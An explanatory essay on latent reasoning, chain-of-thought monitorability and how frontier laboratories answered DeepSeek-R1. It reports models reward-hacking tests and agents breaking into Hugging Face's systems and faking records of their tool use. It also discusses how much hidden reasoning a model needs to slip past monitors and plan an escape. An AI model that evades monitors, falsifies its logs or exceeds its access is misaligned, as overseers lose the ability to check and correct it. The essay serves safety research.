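# How frontier AI laboratories would respond if a smaller developer showed large gains from latent reasoning

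## Written reasoning, latent reasoning and the reasons for restraint

Large language models produce text one small piece at a time. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, the most capable of them have been reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They try an approach, catch a mistake and try another. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. Because it is mostly in ordinary English, people and other models that developers run as monitors can read it for signs that a model is cheating on a task or sabotaging it. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

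Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model carries out in its internal numbers and never writes as text. Every language model does a little of this between one word and the next, but the designs discussed here would allow much more. Commentators informally call the extreme case "neuralese". *What is neuralese?*, an explainer from September 2026, describes it as replacing the model's English journal with a long stream of numbers. In theory, such a stream carries much more information per step than words do, which could make models more capable or cheaper to run. However, a monitor could then check only the model's actions. According to the explainer, the benefits had not been demonstrated at the time, and no public model was known to work this way.

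Frontier laboratories, meaning the developers of the most capable models and here chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have said that they want to keep reasoning readable. The performance or money a developer gives up to do so is its monitorability tax. If latent reasoning brings no real gain, the tax is close to zero and restraint is easy. Restraint is harder if a smaller developer publishes a large gain and everyone can see what laboratories give up by keeping reasoning readable. A demonstration effect occurs when developers change what they do because another developer has shown that something works. It does not include a laboratory that reaches the same design through its own experiments. A result should persuade a well-informed laboratory only if it holds up in a compute-matched comparison, which gives two designs the same amount of computation so that a gain cannot come from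 using more.

The boundary of the frontier is partly a matter of choice. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) defines a general-purpose model, including an unreleased prototype, as "near-frontier" if it is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. As used here, "frontier laboratories" excludes DeepSeek and other makers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify), as well as university groups and start-ups. Despite the size of Meta and Microsoft, a billion-parameter prototype trained by a research team at either company also counts as the kind of small outside result whose influence is at issue here.

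### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, which is a list of often several thousand numbers. It also adds information about the token's position in the text. The vectors pass through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector they started from. After the last layer, an output step turns the final vector of the most recent token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass and yields one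 token.

A model uses the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard. Each layer needs the output of the one below, so a model with 100 layers performs only 100 layers of sequential work for each token. It does a vast amount of arithmetic in parallel within each layer, but this does not help with a calculation in which step 500 depends on the result of step 499.

Attention only partly gets round this, because later tokens can use the model's internal results for earlier tokens only at layers above the ones that produced them. A result computed at layer 40 for one token is available to later tokens above layer 40, but never at layer 1. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call such results "depth-frozen". Only the chosen token returns to the bottom of the stack, where it can go through all the layers again, and it carries far less information than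 a vector would. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, one choice carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a vector of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each holds 64,000 bits.

So a transformer has to write out intermediate steps to solve a long serial problem. Suppose a ball sits under one of five cups, and the input lists a thousand swaps of the cups. Finding the ball means applying the swaps in order or finding a way to combine them in parallel. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, if it must answer at once, can solve only problems that a very weak class of constant-depth circuits can solve. Those circuits can't track arbitrary rearrangements of five objects. If the transformer can first write T intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit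 with T logic gates can solve, provided that its vectors grow slowly with the length of the input.

They also trained transformers on four synthetic tasks. The first was adding numbers and keeping the remainder, which is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for the simplest version. The other three were composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating a logic circuit, all of which complexity theorists believe to be inherently serial. On these three, shallow models succeeded when they wrote out intermediate steps, but models that didn't needed many layers or failed. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while a number proportional to the length itself adds real power on sequential problems.

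These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not establish how hard a problem must be before a particular model with 100 layers has to write out its reasoning.

### Why readable reasoning is useful, and fragile

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) bases a safety argument on this technical limit. The paper has 41 authors, writing as individuals, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. They argue roughly that the most serious harms an AI system might cause, such as sabotaging its developer or copying its own parameters to an outside machine, probably require planning, and that planning requires working memory to store intermediate results. A transformer has to use the chain of thought as that memory for any sufficiently long chain of serial steps, so some of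 the planning behind a serious attack should appear in the text.

This gives the monitor information, but the monitor may not be able to understand it, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. The reason to expect otherwise is that a model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing, so it tends to use words in its reasoning much as people do. Korbak and colleagues use the term "externalized reasoning property" to mean that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can understand it by default.

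"Chain of Thought Monitorability" distinguishes a model's need to reason in text on difficult tasks from its mere propensity to do so. Models often spell out their intentions even on tasks they could do silently, and monitors have caught some writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from habit, which a model could lose or suppress. Even when a model must reason in text, the incriminating part of its plan may be short enough to fit inside a forward pass, leaving only harmless work in the text. The paper also leaves open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning.

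The paper lists four ways developers could lose the property. More reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results regardless of how it gets them, could make the text drift from legible English. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks short, tidy or harmless could teach it to leave things out. Training the final answer could also change the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. And a new architecture could let the model reason at length in its internal vectors, so it might not need to write down any of its thoughts.

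Bad training makes written reasoning less trustworthy but leaves it in place, and a developer may be able to notice and correct the problem. The new architecture is different in kind, because a model with enough internal working memory no longer needs to write out its reasoning. This is why the paper recommends that developers weigh monitorability when they choose an architecture, and why a performance result for latent reasoning also has implications for safety.

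### Three designs and how much each can hide

"Latent reasoning" covers designs that differ greatly in how much reasoning they can hide, depending on how information returns to the model's first layer.

| Design | What reaches the first layer at the next token | Longest computation without readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | The chosen token | One forward pass |
| Looped transformer | The chosen token | One forward pass, with the repeated block counted once per loop |
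| Recurrence across tokens | An internal vector, with or without the chosen token | Roughly one forward pass multiplied by the number of steps |

An ordinary transformer can do more reasoning without writing it out if its developer adds layers. But extra layers make training slower and more expensive, and the developer cannot add more once the model is in use.

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces each token, and the number of repetitions is called the loop count. Sixty layers run twice give about the same depth as 120 separate layers, with about half as many parameters to store. Looping passes nothing extra from one token to the next, so the model can do only a limited amount of hidden computation before it must produce a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, concluded in September 2026 that looping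 is much like making a model bigger and does not do much to obscure the chain of thought. This seems right for a given depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* goes slightly further and guesses that a 32-layer model looped twice may be a little easier to monitor than a 64-layer model, since reusing the same parameters restricts what the model can compute.

Depth could increase, however. The same author points out in reply to a reader that a developer can train a looped model mostly at a low loop count and then run it at a higher one, perhaps after a little further training. If high loop counts turn out to be practical, somebody is much more likely to build a very deep looped model than a very deep ordinary one. The ceiling also doesn't apply to some looped designs, which save memory by letting early loops on a new token use stored results from later loops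 on previous tokens. Information can then travel back down the stack without passing through text, and the hidden depth grows with the length of the answer.

Such growth is normal in a model with recurrence across tokens, which sends an internal vector from one step to the next. The best-known form is continuous thought, in which the model feeds back a vector in place of a word and writes nothing during those steps. In the full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues, the software still samples a token at each step, but it combines that token with the top-layer vector from the previous step and sends both to the bottom of the stack. The transcript looks like any other, but the model also passes information forward through the vectors. Work on such designs is moving quickly. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, December 2026) compares nine earlier designs with a new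 one that gives every part of the stack access to the previous token's results from deeper layers. The largest model in the paper has 4 billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues add that their method does not change the order of growth of serial depth during generation. With or without the feedback, generating T tokens with L layers takes on the order of T × L serial steps. However, the feedback makes the part of that depth that a monitor cannot read far larger. In an ordinary transformer, the path of T × L steps passes through a readable token at the end of every forward pass, and any information passed back to the first layer has to fit into that token. The added channel supplies a path of the same length with no text on it.

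### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, March 2026) proposes comparing architectures by their opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can make without passing through an interpretable intermediate step, such as a token of written reasoning. Counting layers is an unreliable way to measure this because developers disagree about what a layer is.

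The measure is based on circuit depth, an idea from complexity theory. Researchers rewrite the model as a network of simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers, and find the longest path from input to output. Multiplying many pairs of numbers takes one step, because all the multiplications can happen at once. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the first step adds them in pairs and the second adds the two sums. On this count, a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The measure is defined by the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, subject to a limit on size. Without the limit, a gigantic lookup table could replace any computation. Finding the true minimum is not feasible, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models they range from 4,490 for the smallest to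 11,662 for the largest, and they rise only slowly with the length of the text.

The result depends heavily on which steps count as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a Redwood Research paper, offer a rule that a developer can apply before training begins. A step counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable output there.
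- Nobody has since added outputs without a human meaning.
- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

Continuous thoughts and invented tokens that correspond to no word fail this test. Written reasoning passes, by design, even if later training has made it garbled. A low figure therefore shows how little a model can do without text, but not that anyone can understand the text.

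For a standard transformer the paper gives an approximate formula,

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of each vector, S the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. A hypothetical model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens comes to 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Looping the whole stack twice gives 10,320. A thousand continuous thoughts give about 5.2 million. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with written reasoning above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Continuous thought at length is thus far outside the range of existing models, while a looped model may sit well inside it.

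But they do not regard modest looping as harmless. The depth of ordinary models has grown so slowly that even doubling it through loops would equal years of normal growth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the same kind of measure in September 2026, when he said that GPT-6 Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Sheffield and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure on this measure to a flaw in their definition, which gives full weight to long sequences of operations that each take very little compute. Their rules for what counts as a single operation also differ from those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the two papers' figures are not interchangeable.

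### How much hidden depth is too much?

A measure of depth does not establish where the danger starts. Fabien Roger proposed an early threshold in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, a post that set out terms for a forecasting question. By his definition, an AI "primarily" uses text only if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through a format made up mostly of words or pieces of words. He counts only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications, two for each attention step and two for each feed-forward step. A forward pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has about 400. These operations are much coarser units than the gates in a circuit, so his threshold is not comparable with the figure of 11,662 for Gemma 3.

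Dividing the limit of 100,000 serial operations by GPT-3's 400 gives 250, so a developer of a looped model could run the whole of GPT-3 250 times for every token, and the model would still count as reasoning primarily in text. Roger also draws a comparison with the human brain. If a neuron takes a millisecond to process a signal and fire, 100,000 serial operations correspond to 100 seconds of brain activity between one word and the next.

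Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a co-author of the 2025 monitorability paper, thinks that limits of this kind offer little protection. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes his response to the idea that a looped model is safe because it emits a token every so often. He had been asking specialists in circuit complexity about the argument, and they agreed so far that for a limit on depth to be useful, "you have to bound it very low". If the depth is in the hundreds, he wrote, "this is a fake bound". The essay's author takes him to mean hundreds of layers, since existing models already exceed a hundred serial operations. On that reading, a limit of 250 loops of GPT-3, or some 24,000 layers in sequence, is far too high to be meaningful.

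Roger was defining a forecast, not proposing a safety standard. But Irving's objection also bears on the claim that current models are shallow enough, and the evidence for that claim is thinner. Some of it comes from research on no-CoT time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can do without writing any reasoning. The essay's author, who worked on that research, reports that having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling of the horizon. At that rate, twice as many layers would multiply the horizon by about six. The author has limited confidence in the figure, because the open-weight models compared also differed in other ways, and expects loops to help less than new layers would. A rough estimate by Joey Yudelson suggests that extra layers help less with evading monitors, the ability that matters most, and that a model would need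 six to eight times as many layers to double its success at this on SHADE-Arena, a test in which models pursue a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one.

How much depth is dangerous also depends on how much hidden reasoning a model needs to get past a monitor. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and faked records of their own tool use. After that, the author lowered their estimate of how much hidden reasoning is needed. A model that can fake such records needs only enough hidden reasoning to do so, and can then plan the rest of its escape unmonitored rather than inside one forward pass. The author guesses that a model twice as deep as GPT-4 could not devise a robust scheme of this kind, but that one 10 or 20 times as deep might.

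## DeepSeek-R1: how frontier laboratories responded to an outsider's result

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-known case of an outsider putting pressure on frontier laboratories. R1 writes its reasoning in text, as OpenAI's o1 does, so it doesn't show whether latent reasoning works. The case is relevant here only for how laboratories responded when a smaller developer published a strong result along with the means to reproduce it.

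### What DeepSeek showed

DeepSeek took V3, a language model it had released a month earlier, and trained its base version by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the procedure. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. A program checks the final answer to a maths problem, or runs the model's code against test cases, and gives each attempt a reward. It also rewards the model for marking off its reasoning from its answer. Each attempt then receives a score called its advantage:

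advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 are correct and only correctness counts, each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody has to grade the intermediate steps or write solutions for the model to imitate.

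DeepSeek used only this method to make a first model, R1-Zero. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples, further rounds of training and a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. When Guo and colleagues tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, maths scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek thus accepted a small monitorability tax, losing some performance to make the reasoning more readable, though it did so to please users and not to help monitors.

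On the main benchmarks R1 came close to the December 2024 version of o1:

| Benchmark | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
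| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The o1 scores are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so the two models may not have been tested under the same conditions. R1 clearly trailed o1 in science, code editing and recall, but the two were about level on the maths and competitive programming that R1's training had targeted.

DeepSeek also released R1's weights under the permissive MIT licence, which allows other developers to train new models on R1's outputs, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. DeepSeek did this itself, using about 800,000 examples to teach six smaller open-weight models from other companies to reason in the same style. By September 2025, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Outside researchers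 told the magazine that other groups' replication attempts supported DeepSeek's recipe.

### What was news to the laboratories

Frontier laboratories already knew that the method worked. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it attributed the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. The software developer Simon Willison quoted that passage at the time in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay of 29 January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic and many other companies had found the same gains, and that R1 "essentially replicates" o1. He thought V3 was the real innovation, and said that Anthropic had noticed it in December. DeepSeek had also previewed a smaller version of R1 in November, which gave attentive laboratories two months' warning.

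R1-Zero may be an exception, because it is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Anthropic had already found that a model could learn to reason this well without first imitating worked examples. If they had not, they would have learned a simpler way to make reasoning models, which they had already decided to make.

Cost was a more plausible surprise, but many people misunderstood the figure that made headlines in January. The figure, about $5.6 million, was for V3. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and warned that the total left out earlier research and trial runs. The company gave no figure for R1 until September 2025, when a peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in *Nature*, as CTV News reported. That figure, $294,000 for 147,000 chip-hours, covers training R1-Zero and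 R1 and preparing some of the data. It excludes the cost of V3, on which both were built, and of preliminary experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips.

Amodei argued that even V3's cost was unremarkable. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also somewhat weaker than the American models of a year earlier, which he counted as another factor of two, so V3 would have been on trend at about an eighth of their cost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's comparable model, had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, V3 cost between a sixth and a fifth as much. He added that DeepSeek reportedly owned some 50,000 advanced chips worth around $1 billion, so its total spending was not vastly different from an American laboratory's.

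Amodei ran a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play the result down. But a calculation by someone with less at stake supports the same conclusion. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and gets about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. OpenAI later used 2.1 million chip-hours on the similar H100 to train its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

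Investors reacted much more strongly. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing $593 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Gulf Today's *DeepSeek's AI model jolts global tech firms* (2025) reported that the shares were up nearly 6% in Frankfurt by Tuesday. Amodei called the fall baffling. In his account, companies put any savings straight into training better models, so cheaper training does not reduce demand for chips. He expected American laboratories to adopt whichever of DeepSeek's efficiency ideas they had not already found and apply them to training runs costing billions. This is the clearest forecast by a frontier laboratory's leader that an outsider's techniques would spread, and it concerned techniques with no obvious safety drawbacks.

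### Earlier releases and lower prices

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first responded in a post on X. He praised R1, especially for its price, promised much better models and said "We will pull up some releases." BGR observed at the time that OpenAI had already announced o3, the successor to o1. By the end of the month the company had released o3-mini, a small version of o3 that *Reasoning in High Gear* describes as faster and less expensive than o1. R1 may have brought the release forward by days or weeks, but OpenAI must have begun work on the model well before R1 came out.

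It is similarly hard to show that R1 pushed prices down, because they had already been dropping quickly for years. Amodei's example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outscored the original GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks 15 months later at about a tenth of the price. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) called R1's pricing "cut-rate", and a free model of similar quality gives customers bargaining power. But a price cut in early 2025 would have been likely with or without DeepSeek, and no laboratory publicly credited R1 with one. Altman did concede, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 31 January, that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years", as Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* reported.

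### How much reasoning users could see

R1 probably had its most direct effect on what ChatGPT showed its users. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning and displayed only a high-level overview, partly to stop rivals from using the text, as TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explained. DeepSeek let users read all of R1's reasoning. On 6 February, less than three weeks after R1's release, OpenAI began showing free and paying users a more detailed account of o3-mini's reasoning. TechCrunch (2025) attributed the change to pressure from DeepSeek and other rivals. OpenAI said users had asked to understand how the model reached its answers and trusted it more when they could, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*.

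These explanations are compatible. Amodei suspected that R1 attracted so much attention largely because people could watch it think, and wrote that DeepSeek had shown that users found this interesting. OpenAI had kept its previous policy since September and relaxed it within weeks of a competitor's success with the opposite policy, so R1 very likely determined at least the timing of the change.

However, this was a change to a product's interface. OpenAI told TechRadar that the raw chain of thought would stay hidden, and users got a reorganised version of it. OpenAI's own monitors could read the original both before and after the change, so the episode had almost no bearing on monitorability.

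R1 also gave laboratories a reason to reveal less of their models' reasoning. In late January David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had built its models partly by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, but he gave no details. Fortune (2025) reported that he expected the leading American companies to take steps against distillation within months. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but deny deliberately adding such material in the last phase of that training. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *What I learned this week* that laboratories were responding to distillation by hiding their models' chain of thought.

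### OpenAI's return to open weights

In the same Reddit session, somebody asked Altman whether OpenAI would release model weights. He answered that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not all his colleagues agreed and the matter was not OpenAI's highest priority (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Two months later, on 31 March, he announced an open-weight reasoning model. OpenAI released it on 5 August as gpt-oss, in two sizes. These were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

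Altman wrote in March that OpenAI had been thinking about an open-weight release "for a long time" but that other priorities had come first, according to TMTPOST's *Sam Altman Announces OpenAI’s First Open-Weight AI Model in Years* (2025). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, pointed to customers who wanted to adapt models to special tasks or run them on their own machines. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek was the apparent cause, but that business customers wanted open models anyway and a fully closed approach was harder to justify as OpenAI's lead narrowed. R1 most likely turned a low-priority idea into a product. Its influence on the rest of the American industry is harder to see, since Meta and Google had been releasing open weights for some time. DeepSeek had used Meta's Llama models for two of the six small models it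 taught to reason.

OpenAI kept the weights of its best models, including o3, private. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the larger gpt-oss model as close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and says that techniques from o3 and other internal systems informed the training.

OpenAI also kept one of its safety practices. It says in the same announcement that it did not directly supervise the chain of thought of either gpt-oss model, because it considers the lack of supervision critical for detecting misbehaviour. DeepSeek, besides rewarding consistent language, had used a reward for harmlessness that judged R1's reasoning as well as its answers. Korbak and colleagues warn against this practice. So OpenAI followed DeepSeek on openness but not on a training method that could have made monitoring less reliable. This is only weak evidence of restraint, because OpenAI had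 nothing to gain by copying the method. There was no sign that rewarding the reasoning made R1 more capable, and the language reward had made it slightly less capable.

### How a latent-reasoning result would compare

A small developer with a convincing result could publish its recipe and weights, as DeepSeek did with R1. A frontier laboratory could then test the claims on its own machines instead of relying on the developer's benchmarks, and it would know that its competitors could do the same. If the method were cheap, the laboratory's customers and investors might also ask why it was spending more for the same performance.

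A low cost would need careful interpretation, though. Amodei attributed R1's low cost partly to the fact that reinforcement learning for reasoning was new. He argued that companies were still spending so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and that for a while any company with a strong base model could compete. A new latent-reasoning method might also improve quickly on a small budget, but that wouldn't show how it would compare with written reasoning after heavy investment in both.

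R1's written reasoning helped it spread in ways that a latent design could not easily repeat. R1 became famous partly because users could read its reasoning, and it was easy to imitate because developers could train an ordinary transformer on that text. A model that reasons in vectors produces no such text. Other developers would have to run its published weights or train a model with a suitable architecture, and the public would see little more than scores, speed and prices.

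The R1 case differs from a latent reasoning result mainly in what the laboratories would have to give up. When R1 appeared, OpenAI already sold a reasoning model and Anthropic was already working on the same kind of training. Neither had avoided written reasoning on principle, so their choices after R1 concerned price, timing, secrecy and licensing. They have so far chosen to forgo extensive latent reasoning, at least in part because it would weaken monitoring. GLM-5.4, an open-weight looped model from November 2026, is closer to that situation than R1 was. A laboratory that wanted to follow such a result would usually also have to change its architecture and train again, which takes far longer than changing what ChatGPT displays, as OpenAI did in February 2025. The speed of that response is therefore a poor guide to how fast a laboratory would adopt latent reasoning.

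## Coconut and its successors: reasoning in vectors in place of words

The best-known attempt to replace written reasoning with vectors is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego described it in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, and published their code so that any laboratory could test the idea. But they tested Coconut on a small, old model, and it scored lower than written reasoning on school arithmetic, so it put nobody under the pressure that R1 did. Better evidence comes from 2026, when several groups tested its successors on larger models.

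### How Coconut works

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, give an ordinary transformer a second mode, which skips the choice of token:

- ordinary step: next input = e(x), where the model draws token x from softmax(W · h)
- continuous thought: next input = h

Here h is the final vector, often called the last hidden state, and W is the matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns those scores into probabilities, and e(x) is the vector for token x. One marker after the question switches the model into latent mode, and another switches it back to text. In most experiments, the researchers fixed the number of vectors in advance.

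A model that has only received word vectors as input can't make much use of its own output vectors, so Hao and colleagues train it in stages, starting from written solutions. In one example from GSM8k, a collection of grade-school maths problems, John's grass grows half an inch a month, and he pays $100 each time to have it cut from 4 inches to 2. The question is how much he pays per year. The four written steps are 4 − 2 = 2, 2 / 0.5 = 4, 12 / 4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300. The model first learns to write all four. In the next stage, two vectors replace the first step, and the model learns to write the other three. Then four vectors replace two steps, and six replace three. In the last stage, the model still produces six vectors but has to give the answer without any written steps.

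In *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the quantity that training minimises at stage k is

−log p(s₍ₖ₊₁₎, …, s₍M₎ | hₖ, x),

averaged over the training problems, where x is the question, s₁ to s₍M₎ are the written steps and hₖ is the latent state that replaces the first k of them. Nothing in the formula requires the vectors to encode the steps they replace. They only have to help the model predict the text that comes next, so they could store the information in a form that has no equivalent in words.

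Hao and colleagues thought reasoning in vectors would help most with search. They built ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that list facts about invented categories and ask which of two categories someone belongs to. In one puzzle, Alex is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus, and each leads to further categories. A model that reasons in words has to name one branch and follow it. The written-reasoning model reached a dead end and added a link that wasn't among the facts.

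A vector can leave the choice of branch open. The researchers tested this by switching the model back to text after each vector and measuring the probability it gave to each category. After one vector, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two, it had moved down a level and gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is under "grimpus", not "lempus". A search that followed only the most probable category at each step would have chosen lempus and missed rorpus. The model ended at an irrelevant category when it had to start writing after one vector, but solved the puzzle when it had two. The researchers compare this process to breadth-first search, which examines every branch at one level before going deeper.

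In theory, latent reasoning can save more steps as the problem grows. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) cites a result by Zhu and colleagues about deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Latent reasoning can do this in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network, whereas written reasoning would need a number proportional to the square of that size.

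### Coconut's results, and what its controls showed

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, on GSM8k, ProsQA and ProntoQA. ProntoQA is an easier set of logic puzzles than ProsQA, with fewer distracting branches. These scores are now of historical interest, but the controls in the lower rows still help in interpreting later work.

| Training method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
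|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with blank tokens in place of vectors | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Answer only, no reasoning in training | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |

Coconut used less compute than written reasoning on all three tasks. On GSM8k, the only task that involved calculation, it needed about 8 steps per problem against 25, and 0.09 seconds against 0.26, but its accuracy was almost nine percentage points lower. On ProsQA its accuracy was almost 20 points higher, and this result made the method famous. But control models that went through the same training stages with blank tokens in place of the vectors, or with nothing at all, did about as well on ProsQA, so the staged training accounts for nearly all of that gain. The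 vectors clearly helped only on GSM8k, where they added about 10 points over blank tokens.

The benefit also shrank in larger models. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Coconut scored 31.7% on GSM8k, compared with 26.0% for answering directly. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 43.6% and 42.2%. Hao and colleagues suggest that long training on text makes it harder for a model to switch to reasoning in vectors, and they expected that outperforming written reasoning in all cases would require training in latent space from the start.

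So a frontier laboratory that read the paper in December 2024 would have found an interesting prototype but no performance reason to adopt it. Laboratories kept their models reasoning in text through 2025, but this is weak evidence of restraint because, judging by these results, they gave up nothing by doing so.

### What happens when the reasoning gets longer

CODI, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops the stages. The model learns to solve each problem both by writing out its reasoning and by producing a fixed number of vectors, usually six. Training makes its internal activations just before the answer in the vector version more like those in the written version. In a comparison by Fan and colleagues on GSM8k, CODI nearly matched written reasoning at GPT-2's size (42.0% against 42.7%) but was almost 11 points behind at 3 billion parameters (60.8% against 71.5%).

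GSM8k makes such methods look better than they are. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models: A Tale of Two Regimes* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) found that more than half of the 385,000 problems in the usual training set reduce to 100 templates. The solutions are also bare equations, about 27 tokens long. In the main experiment, the researchers made the written reasoning progressively longer and more natural. Each time, they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to reason in text, and fine-tuned the same model with latent methods on the same problems. The latent methods were CODI, some closely related methods and a new one called C-MTP, in which each vector is the average of the vectors for two to four consecutive words.

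| Problems and style of written solution | Average length of written reasoning | Written reasoning | Best latent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k, equations only | 27 tokens | 61.9% | 54.0% |
| GSM8k, full sentences | 70 tokens | 53.7% | 47.8% |
| GSM8k, solutions in a chatbot's usual style | 174 tokens | 44.0% | 35.2% |
| MATH (high-school problems) | 350 tokens | 23.8% | 9.9% |

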